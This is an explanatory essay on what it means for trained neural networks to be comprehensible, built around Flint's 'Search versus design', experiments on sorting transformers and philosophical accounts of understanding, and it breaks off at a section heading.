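# Comprehensible artifacts: what it means for an AI system to be understood by those who build and review it

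## What it means to ask whether a system is understood

An engineered system is comprehensible to the extent that people can grasp how it works and use that knowledge. Most machines and computer programs are comprehensible to some degree, because somebody had to work out how they would function before building them. Neural networks, the main component of today's artificial intelligence, instead come from an automatic procedure called training, and they can do a task very well even though nobody, including their developers, can say how they do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists the poorly understood inner workings of AI models among the reasons their risks are hard to manage.

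*Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) uses the task of putting a list of numbers in order to contrast two ways of engineering. A programmer can write a sorting program in a few lines that find the smallest number in the list, move it to the end of a second list, and repeat until the first list is empty. Someone who reads those lines can see why the result must be in order. Each round moves the smallest number left, so no later number can be smaller than an earlier one. Each round also shortens the first list by one, so the program must stop. This argument doesn't depend on the length of the list, so it holds even for lists that nobody has tried.

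Now suppose a developer trains a neural network to sort, and the network passes every test. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment many times in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, training small networks to sort 16 different whole numbers and changing only the random starting values. The networks that learned the task scored 100%. Some of them also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly. Others failed on long lists and on short lists of consecutive integers, such as the numbers from 40 to 55 in scrambled order.

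The test scores did not reveal this. They came from a *black-box test*, which checks only inputs and outputs, and the lists that caused trouble almost never turn up by chance. When the numbers range from 1 to 128, as in some of these experiments, only about one in a billion billion random 16-number lists is a run of consecutive integers, and training covered about 250 million lists.

### Designed and trained systems

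A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, which are loosely inspired by brain cells. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The connection strengths are the network's weights. The weights and a few other adjustable values are its parameters.

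A network's weights start out random, so its output is useless until training improves them in small steps. The network is shown an example, such as a shuffled list, and a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the right one. An algorithm then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After enough repetitions, the network can do the task. This method is called deep learning when the network has many layers. The large models behind chatbots are first pre-trained on billions or trillions of pieces of text and images, then post-trained with selected examples and rewards that shape how they respond.

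Most of these models are transformers, a type of network whose distinctive component is attention. For each position in the input, an attention head computes how much to draw on each of the other positions. A layer may contain one head or several. The sorting networks above were also transformers, with two layers of one head each.

Developers choose the type of network, the training data and the loss, but not what happens inside the finished network. OpenAI writes of its own models in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". The loss measures only outputs, so nothing in training pushes the network towards an internal arrangement that a person could follow. Two networks that work quite differently inside can have the same loss.

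That is what happened with the sorting networks. When Gatmiry and colleagues switched off the second attention layer, some networks kept their full accuracy and others dropped to about zero. They call the unaffected networks single-stage, because they need only one attention layer, and the others two-stage, because they need both. Nobody had asked for either type, and in one set of 100 networks, 26 came out two-stage. Making the second layer's starting weights slightly larger (a scale of 0.013 instead of 0.010) made all of them two-stage, while a similar increase in the first layer made none of them two-stage.

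Training data can have the same kind of unplanned effect. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied a still smaller network, with one layer and two attention heads, that sorts ten numbers between 0 and 50. Its *mechanism*, meaning the parts and steps inside a thing that produce what it does, is simple enough to put into words. After writing each number, the network attends to the next larger number in the list and copies it to the output. When the network was trained on ordinary random lists, the two heads divided the range of numbers between them. When the researchers removed many of the widely spaced lists, reducing the average gap between neighbouring numbers from about 4.7 to 2.2, one head did the copying and the other partly counteracted it.

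*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes neural networks as grown rather than built, and points out that the resulting ignorance of how they work is odd. A researcher with access to a network can read every weight exactly, repeat any computation and alter any value inside it, whereas a biologist has nothing like this access to a living cell. Still, it is far from obvious how to get from knowing every number to understanding how the network does its task. Developers have the data but lack an *explanation*, an answer to why or how the network behaves as it does.

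### Understood as what, by whom and for what

The question "Is this system understood?" cannot be answered until someone specifies what is to be understood, by whom, and for what purpose.

An *artifact* is anything people make for a purpose, such as a car, a program, a trained network, or a network together with the software around it. Whether an AI system is understood can depend on which of these someone means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and other software. An engineer may know every line of that software without knowing how the model arrives at an answer. "Scaffolding", the additional software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer, is also code that programmers can read.

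The training process is another possible object of understanding, and people can master it without understanding its product. Gatmiry and colleagues can steer almost any of their networks towards one type or the other, but their explanation of why this works (larger starting weights may cause a layer to develop its structure earlier) is only a plausible guess. The object may also be a single behaviour. OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, and traced how one of them selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a quoted string in code. The few connections the researchers found still performed this task after they deleted the rest of the model. Large parts of these models remain unexplained, so two people who disagree about whether researchers understand the model could both be partly right.

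Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that anyone asking whether a machine-learning system is interpretable should also ask to whom, and they sort the people around a system by role. Two of these roles, creators and examiners, correspond to builders, who make the system, and reviewers, who judge it without having made it. Other people operate the system, act on its output or are affected by the resulting decisions. An overseer, who watches a system while it runs and can step in, may need less detail than a builder but needs it sooner. Reviewers often start with less information than builders because companies publish little about how they develop their most advanced models.

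These people want different things, which can conflict. In one scenario from Tomsett and colleagues, a lender uses a model to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. The applicant wants to know how to lower their risk score, but the lender may not want to reveal this for fear that applicants will game the model. Someone whose personal records were used to train the model wants to know what deleting those records would achieve. Deletion takes effect at once if the model looks up stored examples for each prediction, but it has no effect on a neural network until the developer retrains it. To learn this, the person needs to know what type of model the lender uses, but not how it weighs an application.

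The purpose of understanding a system is the part people most often leave unsaid. To use a system, someone needs to know what to give it and where it tends to go wrong. To repair it, they need to know which part to change and what else the change will affect. To predict its behavior, they need knowledge that carries over to inputs nobody has tried. To approve it for a dangerous setting, they need some grounds for ruling out serious failures altogether, which is probably the hardest demand. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on explaining neural networks often leaves its purpose unstated. They want researchers to say who is supposed to act on a finding and what decision it supports. In their example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and she can't learn that from a map of the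 pixels that influenced the model.

Whether someone understands a system can depend on what she needs to do with it, even if her knowledge stays the same. Suppose an engineer has read everything that Gatmiry and colleagues found about single-stage networks. She knows that the attention layer picks out a few candidates close in value to the correct next number, and that such a network has trouble when the numbers in a list are close together. She understands the network well enough to predict what kind of list it will get wrong, but not to repair it by editing its weights, because the researchers can only hypothesise about how the remaining layers choose one number from the candidates.

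Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) state in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that understanding is adequate or inadequate only relative to a recipient, an object and a purpose. In their example, a materials scientist and a community representative both understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities, though neither could do the other's job.

Under this formula, a company can claim to understand its model when it knows only how to sell access to it, but the claim is then true only for that purpose. Because the company has to name the purpose, a reviewer can see how little the claim covers. Zhu and colleagues add that whether an explanation is true does not depend on who receives it, even though its adequacy does, so an explanation can fully satisfy its audience and still be false.

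### A working definition

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. A working definition from this field is that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it.

The definition requires knowledge of mechanisms, so a long record of good test results does not count, however well it has served as a guide so far. The knowledge must also be useful, so being able to recite all the weights is not enough. The definition does not specify who must have the knowledge or how much prediction is enough, and the formula of Zhu and colleagues helps here. Together, the definition and the formula describe understanding as a person's sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of how or why something works, relative to a purpose,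 which shows in what the person can infer and do. Philosophers have more exacting accounts and disagree about how understanding relates to knowledge, but this description is enough to test a claim that a system is understood.

The sorting networks provide such a test. Someone who has seen only the perfect scores would predict that all the networks can sort consecutive integers, but the single-stage ones can't. Knowing which networks are single-stage improves the prediction, but someone might still wrongly conclude that a network must use both of its attention layers to be reliable on long lists. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads, every network was single-stage and still worked on long lists. On the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, the two-stage networks did worse than the single-stage ones on long inputs.

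To predict how a network will do on longer lists, a person has to know not just how many layers it uses but which inputs its mechanism handles badly and how often those inputs will come up. In sorting, numbers that lie close together are rare in short lists and common in long ones, and in the one-head networks only the two-stage mechanism handles them reliably. In finding the minimum, long lists contain many values close to the smallest one, and the two-stage networks fail on those inputs.

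## The definition of a comprehensible artifact

The working definition above describes what a person grasps about an artifact and what she can do with that understanding. In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint asks what an artifact has to be like for anyone to understand it in that way. He answers with three short definitions, each using the one before.

### Stories and abstraction layers

Flint calls an account of an artifact a *story*, and a story is *helpful* if it is both simple and accurate. Someone with a helpful story can use the artifact while ignoring most of its details. A carpenter building a shed knows that a two-by-four will bear the load, that she can cut it to any length or at an angle, and that it won't bend. She doesn't need to know how the sawmill made it. A programmer who stores data in Postgres, a widely used database program, thinks of adding a row to a table and later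 getting the same row back. That account is enough to work with, though it leaves out most of what happens in the computer's memory.

"Simple" here means convenient for a human mind, not necessarily short. In Flint's examples, a collection of linked database tables is complex but easy to understand for people who already have the underlying ideas, while a ring, a structure in abstract algebra, is hard for people who have nothing to compare it with.

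"Accurate" also has a special meaning. A story is accurate if a person can treat the artifact as though it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. Every story leaves something out, so Flint wants the direction of its errors to be as clear as possible. Correct prediction is not enough for him, because someone may be able to predict exactly what a device will do and still not know how to use it as part of something larger, which is the use he cares about most.

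He came across an inaccurate story while writing a small program to set up projects on Google's cloud service. One request kept returning the error code 403, which by convention means that the user lacks permission, so he spent some time changing how his program logged in. The service turned out to return the same code for projects that did not exist yet. The mistake was his own, because he had assumed that the service followed the convention and hadn't read the documentation.

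Flint defines an *abstraction layer* as an artifact together with a helpful story about it. People can therefore sometimes create an abstraction layer without changing the artifact, just by finding a better story.

### From abstraction layers to comprehensible artifacts

A *comprehensible artifact* is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with "only a limited amount of construction" between the parts and the whole. Applying this definition to a car means applying it to the engine, then to the engine's parts, and so on. Flint says this process stops at raw machinery that does the work. He gives no separate rule for these lowest parts, but the natural reading is that a part without subparts qualifies if it has a helpful story and is small enough for a person to examine directly.

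The *glue* is the construction that joins the parts. In a program, it includes the code that calls the functions and passes results from one to the next. A user can ignore the glue, but anyone who wants to know how the artifact works, or whether its story is true, has to read it. Flint therefore wants an upper bound on the glue in every layer, so that a reader can work down through the whole artifact without having to read more than a fixed amount at once.

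The bound also prevents an ordinary neural network from meeting the definition just because its operations are simple. A commenter under *Search versus design* pointed out that such networks might count as interpretable, since they consist of simple mathematical operations glued together. Multiplication and addition do have excellent stories, but if they are the parts, the glue includes the whole pattern of weights. There may be billions of weights, too many for any reader to take in.

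Flint's clearest example of a comprehensible artifact is a car. The driver has a simple and accurate story about how to get from one place to another, the owner's manual provides stories about the engine, and the engine can be divided into further parts. Flint attributes this to the way companies make cars. Many engineers had to share the design work, so they tended towards parts that one person could handle without knowing everything about the rest. Flint also applies the test to a tree, though it isn't strictly an artifact because nobody made it. The tree has subsystems, but it fails the test because people have spent centuries working out how trees function and have not finished.

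Flint's third case, a network that labels pictures as cats or dogs, shows how an abstraction layer differs from a comprehensible artifact. The story is that you put in an image in a suitable format and get back a label with a probability. A programmer can rely on that story to build a photo album around the network, so the network and story together form an abstraction layer. To be a comprehensible artifact, the network would also have to be divisible into parts with helpful stories of their own, and when Flint wrote, nobody knew how to divide a network into crisp subsystems. Researchers were still proposing ways to do it five years later, when Lee Sharkey described a method for splitting a network's parameters into components in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

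The description "Give it a list and it returns the numbers in order" is simple, but it is not accurate for the single-stage sorting networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained. A user who relied on it would wrongly expect those networks to sort the numbers from 40 to 55. The networks do not form an abstraction layer with that description, though they might with a longer one that included a warning about closely spaced numbers. The same is true of the cat-and-dog network if some kinds of picture reliably fool it.

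Flint says that to decide whether a trained network really sorts, he would examine the operations and weights in each layer, watch individual numbers pass through, write pseudocode for small pieces of the network, combine these into larger pieces, and then check whether the resulting algorithm is correct. He would be trying to supply, after training, the parts and stories that a programmer creates while writing code.

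### A worked example

Flint gives no figures for the limit on glue, but some invented ones make its effect clear. Suppose that every part of a program has at most 7 subparts and 50 lines of glue, and that the hierarchy has five levels, counting the whole program as the first. At its largest, the program then contains

1 + 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,801 parts,

and 2,801 × 50 = 140,050 lines. (The 50 lines in each of the lowest parts have nothing to join, so they are raw machinery, but someone still has to read them.)

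To check one part, a reader looks at its 50 lines and the stories of its 7 subparts. She assumes for the moment that those stories are true, without opening the subparts, and works out whether the lines would then do what the part is supposed to do. She later checks each subpart the same way, and can forget everything else while she does. She never holds more than 50 lines, 7 stories and the claim she is checking in her head at once.

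A sixth level would bring the program to 19,608 parts and 980,400 lines without increasing how much she has to understand at each step. But at a quarter of an hour per part, the five-level program takes about 700 hours to check, or four months of full-time work, and the six-level one takes well over two years. The definition limits how much a person has to understand at once, but not how long it takes to understand everything.

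Whether this matters depends on her purpose. An engineer tracing a single fault may be able to follow one path from top to bottom, through 5 parts, 250 lines and 28 stories. A reviewer who must rule out a serious fault anywhere in the program has to do all 2,801 checks, unless she shares the work or accepts some of the stories without checking them.

### Design and search

According to *Search versus design*, designers build comprehensible artifacts by alternating between two activities. In *construction*, they put materials together until something works. In *factorization*, they rearrange what they have made into parts that can each be explained with a simple story. Flint's cloud program, for example, had to check repeatedly whether a new project was ready, and stop after a time limit. When this code became complicated, he moved it into its own function. After that, he could forget the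 details and remember only that the function waits for the project and reports success or failure.

Too much construction makes a system like a house where electricians keep adding cables without removing the old ones. People lose track of how it works and begin to misuse it. But a team can also factorize too early, dividing a system into neat parts before building anything. Designers learn what their materials are like by building, so the explanations behind an early division tend to be wrong.

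The evidence for this account of design is thin. Flint observed himself writing the cloud program for about five hours over three days, noting every ten minutes what he was working on and how he knew to work on it. He spent most of the time on construction and factorized in only a few places. He was not testing a hypothesis, and he suspects that a project with harder algorithms might have gone differently. Still, many programmers would probably recognise the pattern.

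Flint uses *search* to mean specifying an objective and having a process try many candidates until one scores well. Training a neural network is an example. Computing the loss evaluates the current network, each small change to the weights is a step of construction, and no step corresponds to factorization. One commenter noted that people engineered by search long before they had computers, since farmers bred crops and livestock in roughly this way. Flint expects search to produce unwieldy artifacts because comprehensible ones are such a small minority. Among all valid Python programs, for example, tangled ones far outnumber those a colleague would approve. Even if training started from a well-organised network, he argues, the next adjustment would most likely make it less organised.

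This argument rests on counting, and it holds only if search has no tendency of its own towards orderly results.

### The objection from evolution

A commenter on Flint's essay objected that biological evolution is a form of search, yet it produced bodies with organs. The commenter predicted that deep learning would also produce fairly modular minds, and added that modularity makes search more useful because a change to one part can leave the others unchanged.

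The commenter quoted John Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), which draws on a textbook by Uri Alon about biological circuits. Biologists can map a network of proteins, have an algorithm divide it into clusters, and test statistically how separate the clusters are. They can also make bacteria follow a different chemical by swapping their receptor circuits. Wentworth's explanation is that systems become modular when their environment is modular. An animal's food can change while the air it breathes stays the same, so digestion and breathing end up in separate organs. The requirements for a ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, hardly vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

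Flint accepted the facts, having already written that trees and human bodies contain subsystems, presumably because a genome can hold only so much information. He replied in the thread that "comprehensibility = modularity + stories". He said that image-recognition networks also seem somewhat modular but are still very hard to tease apart. Two other readers disagreed about how much modularity helps us understand a system. One was struck by how much sense an animal's gut, bones and muscles make at first sight. The other replied that they stop making sense as soon as somebody tries to use the knowledge, as in medicine or nutrition.

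I take the objection to leave Flint's definition intact and to damage his explanation of why trained networks fail it.

If search can produce separable parts under the right conditions, a trained network may have such parts that nobody has found yet. Wentworth writes in his *Book Review* of Alon's textbook that he used to see no reason to expect structure that people could understand in organisms or deep neural networks, and that the book did much to change his mind. Calcott (2014) likewise uses examples from engineering to challenge some common contrasts between engineering and evolution. If the tree's parts are separable enough, biologists could also make it comprehensible by finding the missing stories, without changing the tree itself.

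### Whether the artifact works because of its story

In the thread under *Search versus design*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, drew the line between design and search differently, distinguishing artifacts that work because of a story from artifacts that work because a process evaluated them. He granted that most real things work for both reasons, since designers test and revise, and that designers may search through possibilities in their heads without noticing. But if a search procedure looked for a network and a helpful story about it at the same time, the story still wouldn't be the reason the network works. Christiano thought the result might be about as bad for safety as a network with a story added later.

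Flint answered that he had not thought of the story as causing anything. An air conditioner doesn't run because of its instruction manual, and the manufacturer may well have written the manual last. The manual only has to give a true account of how the machine works. But he agreed that a joint search would fail, because a search algorithm doesn't understand what it produces and so has no basis for judging whether a story captures how an artifact works. He concluded that artifact and story probably have to grow together, piece by piece, though he had not worked this out formally.

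The definition does not depend on where a story came from. A network and a set of stories found by a joint search would qualify if the stories were simple and accurate at every level. Christiano's distinction concerns what counts as evidence for a story. A programmer who writes the short sorting program uses its story (each round moves the smallest number left) to decide which lines to write. If the story were wrong, the program would probably fail, so its success is some evidence that the story is right. A trained network would sort just as well with a false story attached, so somebody has to check the story against the network's internals.

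### Training for comprehensibility, and automating design

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that Flint had distinguished too sharply between inspecting a system after training and using methods that make it understandable from the start. Developers who have a tool for inspecting finished networks can make its results part of the training objective. In relaxed adversarial training, for instance, an overseer uses inspection tools to judge whether a network meets some condition, and developers train the network on that judgement.

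Flint's essay discusses *Beyond Sparsity* (2018) as a cautionary example. Wu and colleagues trained networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, could approximate them well. The method affected only how closely the outputs matched and did not make the networks work like decision trees inside, as Flint had hoped. In Flint's terms, the tree was a simple story but not an accurate one. On one task, network and tree agreed on about 85–90% of test examples and gave opposite answers on the rest, where the tree could not help explain the network's answer.

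Hubinger's suggestion can avoid this problem if the inspection reaches the network's internals, but it then depends on how good the inspection is. Work on the idea continues. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* sets out the company's plan to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each example, and warns that many such attempts fail because they work against what training is teaching the model. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hope to describe a model's algorithms while it is being trained, which is close to Flint's picture of story and artifact developing together.

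Flint's own proposal is to automate design. Search speeds up as computers get more powerful, whereas design goes at the pace of human thought. He wants computer systems that produce artifacts together with helpful stories, so that design can benefit from computing power too. Researchers could start by modifying machine learning, or by studying human engineers closely and automating some of what they do. He admits that he doesn't know how to do either, and finds factorization the most mysterious part. (Language models that write programs, which were in their infancy in 2020, are an obvious candidate.)

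Christiano suspected that "design" was a catch-all for something very complicated. Flint conceded that automating design might be equivalent to the whole problem of AI, but pointed out that automated design would only have to match what machine learning can produce. In the discussion of a related post, *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information*, Christiano said he preferred to prepare for dangerous search and would fall back on design if that began to seem hopeless.

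A more basic worry is that some tasks may have no comprehensible solution. Neural networks can turn a picture of a horse into a similar picture of a zebra. One commenter suspected that any program for this needs more information about horses and zebras than a person can take in, even if she can follow each small piece. MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* similarly says that designed systems in general have subsystems that are easy to understand, but have "conquered only simple problems so far". An artifact can be very large and still meet Flint's definition, since nobody has to take in 140,050 lines at once. But its information must divide into pieces with stories, and nobody has shown that a network's information about zebras can be divided like that.

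### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should train models that people can understand directly, according to Flint's account of her 2019 paper in *Search versus design*. She considers it a mistake to build an opaque model and then a second model to explain it, because developers optimise the second to persuade people rather than to describe the first accurately. A rule list needs no second model because the rules people read are the model itself. One such list predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for males aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

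Rudin hypothesizes that most opaque models have an interpretable replacement that performs as well or nearly as well. A finite dataset doesn't determine one best model, so many different models will come very close to the best score, and a large enough group of them is likely to include one that people can understand. Flint finds this persuasive. He thinks the main drawback is that good rule lists are much harder to find than good neural networks, but researchers have to develop the algorithms only once. Interpretability is harder to achieve for images. Rudin's prototype networks identify a bird by matching regions of the picture to regions of training pictures, and a person can look at the matches, but the early layers of the network remain opaque.

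Flint criticizes Rudin on two points. First, she asks for models that people understand on sight, like a screwdriver, but he argues that people can also use something like a 3D printer, which is baffling at first but easy with a good manual. Developers should therefore be free to build complex models if they build an accurate, readable manual along with them. Second, he thinks she relies too much on simplicity in the abstract. People reason easily about social situations that would take pages to specify but struggle with parts of algebra that take only a few lines. He suggests that a better measure is the length of the shortest description that uses only concepts the person already has.

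In terms of the worked example, a rule list is an artifact with one level, since it has only a few lines and no subparts. Flint's definition allows for vastly larger artifacts, but their readers depend on stories, which can be false. Rudin's demand seems safer for a decision that depends on a handful of facts about a person, because the description cannot differ from the model. But nobody could meet that demand for something as complicated as an aircraft.

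### What the definition leaves open

Flint's measure of simplicity makes comprehensibility relative to a person, but he does not say which person. One commenter imagined sending a pile of smartphones to Isaac Newton, who could work out hardly anything about them. Flint replied that Newton should also get the documentation, including any background knowledge it presupposes. Some people alive today understand smartphones by the age of 30, having been born knowing no more about them than Newton was, so he could presumably learn the material in less than 30 years. But if a reader is allowed decades of preparation, almost anything with a complete set of textbooks counts as simple. A claim that an artifact is comprehensible therefore has to specify who the reader is and what training they have, much as Zhu and colleagues require for claims about understanding.

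Accuracy raises a similar problem, because whether a story leads to harm or surprise depends on what someone does with the artifact. A story about two-by-fours that is good enough for a shed may not be good enough for a bridge. An error rate that seems low for a single story can also be far too high for a large artifact, because the chance of at least one serious mistake grows with the number of stories. Suppose each of the 2,801 stories in the worked example independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 2,801, or about 6%.

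The limit on glue has no number or unit. Fifty lines of dense mathematics can be harder to follow than 500 lines of routine code, and it's unclear what the equivalent of a line would be in a neural network. The amount of glue also depends on how the artifact is divided. A commenter gave the example of a program that runs on many computers at once. It can be divided by role, into leaders and followers, or by the kinds of data that the computers share in different ways. These divisions interact, so someone reading the code for the leader will keep running into rules about the data, and vice versa. Flint agreed that factorization doesn't always mean splitting an artifact into separate parts.

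## Understanding, compared with knowing, predicting and verifying

A story helps only a person who can understand it, and Flint's definition leaves open what that person gains by understanding it. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts that Carl Hempel, who did founding work on scientific explanation, thought philosophers could ignore understanding because it was a subjective, psychological by-product of science.

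Hempel had a point that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) observes that people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things, and suggests that scientists may do so too. But it holds that understanding itself is a lasting ability, not a feeling, and that people can lack it while feeling sure they have it.

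Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, sort accounts of understanding into two main families. On ability-based accounts, understanding depends on what someone can do, and on model-based accounts it depends on something internal to her, such as a mental model. They ask whether machines understand things, but the division also applies to whether people understand machines.

### What a person who understands can do

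Alison Hills gives the most detailed list of abilities in *Understanding Why* (2016). To understand why something is true, Hills says, a person must correctly believe that it is true because of something else, and must also have that relationship under her control. Such a person can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason when given the conclusion, and she can do both in similar but not identical cases.

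Someone who understands why the short sorting program's output is in order can explain that each round moves the smallest remaining number. If a colleague changes the program to move the largest remaining number instead, she can say at once that the list will come out in descending order. If she sees a list in descending order, she can guess which line the colleague changed.

Some philosophers reply that these abilities add nothing, because anyone who really knows a correct explanation already has them. The dispute matters less to someone judging whether people understand a system, since both sides would test that understanding with new cases.

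Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, is more concerned with how people use theories. A review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his main criterion, which is that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent. One way a theory can be intelligible to scientists is if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often.

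Intelligibility in this sense depends on both a theory and its users. De Regt (2018), in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, says that a theory is intelligible if scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. De Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, say that a theory's intelligibility depends on the context and can change over time. In his book, De Regt reviews nearly three centuries of physics and finds that pictures, mechanisms and causes each helped some physicists and not others. This partly answers the question of which reader Flint has in mind: someone with the skills the story requires.

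The reviewer's most serious objection concerns just-so stories, explanations made up to fit the facts. They can be intelligible, consistent and in line with the evidence, yet it is hard to see how they would give anyone understanding. Hills avoids this problem by requiring the reason to be the real one.

### Understanding and compression

Many computer scientists have a different idea of understanding, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin put as "comprehension is compression". On this view, to understand data is to find a shorter description of it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that understanding and compression are closely connected but not identical. On their account, someone understands a domain if she has a mental model that reflects how its parts depend on one another and helps her predict and compress data about it.

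Prediction leads to compression because nobody has to store what they can predict. A person who sees the pattern in ABABAB can write "repeat AB". In general, a model M compresses some data D if

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D),

where L is length in bits, the binary digits that computers use. L(M) is the length of the model, and L(D | M) is the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained.

Some invented figures for the sorting networks illustrate this. Suppose a tester has 1,000 shuffled lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 128, and wants to record what a network returned for each. One number takes 7 bits, so one list takes 112 bits and the full record takes 112,000. A short sorting program might take 1,000 bits. If the network made no mistakes on these lists, running the program on them reproduces the whole record, so the tester can store 1,000 bits instead of 112,000.

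That is an excellent compression of the test results, but for a single-stage network it amounts to the story "it sorts", which breaks down on the numbers from 40 to 55. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish past data from future data for this reason. People want a model M that makes

L(D_future | M) + λL(M)

as small as possible, where λ is the weight they give to simplicity. But they have only past data to learn from, and may latch on to patterns that won't last. A preference for simple models usually guards against this. It would not have helped the tester, because here the simplest model was the wrong one.

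A compression can also capture the wrong thing. Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating recurring words, but the shorthand would not have helped anyone predict where Venus would be next month. Similarly, a program that makes .zip files finds repeated strings in a text, so it captures a little of the text's structure but nothing of what the text is about. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression always reflects a grasp of some structure, and that we should ask which structure that is.

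The most compact system is also not always the easiest to use. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other standard connectives with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke (↑), which means "not both". But "A or B" then becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and other ordinary statements become much longer. Queloz and Beckmann call this reduction a false economy for everyday reasoning, though they think it is a real discovery about logic. Neural networks, which use only a few kinds of operation, are hard to follow for a similar reason.

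Queloz and Beckmann attribute people's preference for simple models partly to limited memory, but mostly to social life. People who want others to trust them have to be able to show quickly that they know what they are doing, and people who want to teach have to fit what they know into words. Training puts neither pressure on a network, so Queloz and Beckmann expect networks to end up with what they call opaque understanding, which is accurate prediction combined with complexity that nobody can communicate.

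Some human understanding is hard to communicate too. A chess grandmaster may sense that a position is bad without being able to say why. Queloz and Beckmann count this as understanding, because she has a compressed model that works in positions she has never seen. She falls short on Hills's list, since she can't explain the judgement in her own words. An overseer with this kind of feel for a system could be very useful, but a reviewer would have little basis for checking her judgement.

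### Stories that are strictly false

Since every story about an artifact leaves something out, many are false if taken literally. Physicists often treat gas molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another, though no real gas is like that. Catherine Elgin, who calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods", argues in *True Enough* (2017) that they still give people understanding. The idealised gas shares certain features with real gases and makes those features easy to see, and for many purposes the differences are negligible.

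De Regt goes further in *Scientific understanding truth or dare*, arguing that understanding is the skill of using a theory to generate predictions and that it can be separated from truth. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers who disagree say an idealisation helps because of its accurate parts, not its inaccurate ones, so the physicist understands gases because of what the model gets right.

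A strictly false story can give understanding if the person who relies on it knows roughly where it fails. For someone using an artifact, this seems to matter more than how much of the story is false. "This network sorts any list" is wrong about a single-stage network so rarely that random tests almost never reveal the error, while the idealised gas model is at least slightly wrong about every gas. Yet the gas model is the better story, because physicists know that it fails when molecules are crowded together or close to condensing into a liquid, and they know which assumption causes the failure. Queloz and Beckmann similarly say that the mistakes of someone who understands follow a pattern, which reflects the limits of her idealisations. Adding a warning about closely spaced numbers makes the story about the network an ordinary idealisation too.

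### Knowing: the memorised manual

Someone can know why a thing happens without understanding it. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why the house burned down, since his father is right and the boy has good reason to believe him. But the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

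A driver who has memorised her car's workshop manual can correctly recite that a faulty thermostat may cause the engine to overheat. A mechanic also knows that fluid carries heat from the engine to the radiator, and that a stuck thermostat blocks the flow. Suppose the temperature gauge climbs while the cabin heater, which draws heat from the same fluid, blows cold air. The mechanic will suspect that hot fluid isn't circulating, even if she has never seen the two symptoms together. If the manual doesn't mention that combination, the driver can't work out the cause. In Hills's terms, the driver has the right explanation but can't apply it to a similar case.

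In the harder version of this case, the driver has a manual that covers everything. She answers every question as well as the mechanic, so no test of her answers can tell them apart. Chen and colleagues connect this problem to two thought experiments. John Searle imagined a person in a closed room who answers messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. He claimed that this person understands no Chinese. Ned Block imagined a machine that imitates intelligent conversation by looking up its replies. A purely ability-based account may imply that the driver understands, while a model-based account implies that she doesn't, because she has no model of how the parts of the engine affect one another.

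In practice nobody could write such a manual for anything complicated. There are about 2 × 10³³ ways to list 16 different numbers between 1 and 128, so a complete table of a sorting network's behaviour would need that many entries. A person who keeps giving correct answers about unfamiliar cases must be relying on something more compact than a table. Queloz and Beckmann use this kind of reasoning to explain why people use the concept of understanding. A record of past success is slow to collect, and two people with identical exam marks may do very differently on new problems. Asking a few well-chosen questions about why something works, or what would happen if it changed, can reveal the difference much sooner.

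### Predicting: a copy of the model

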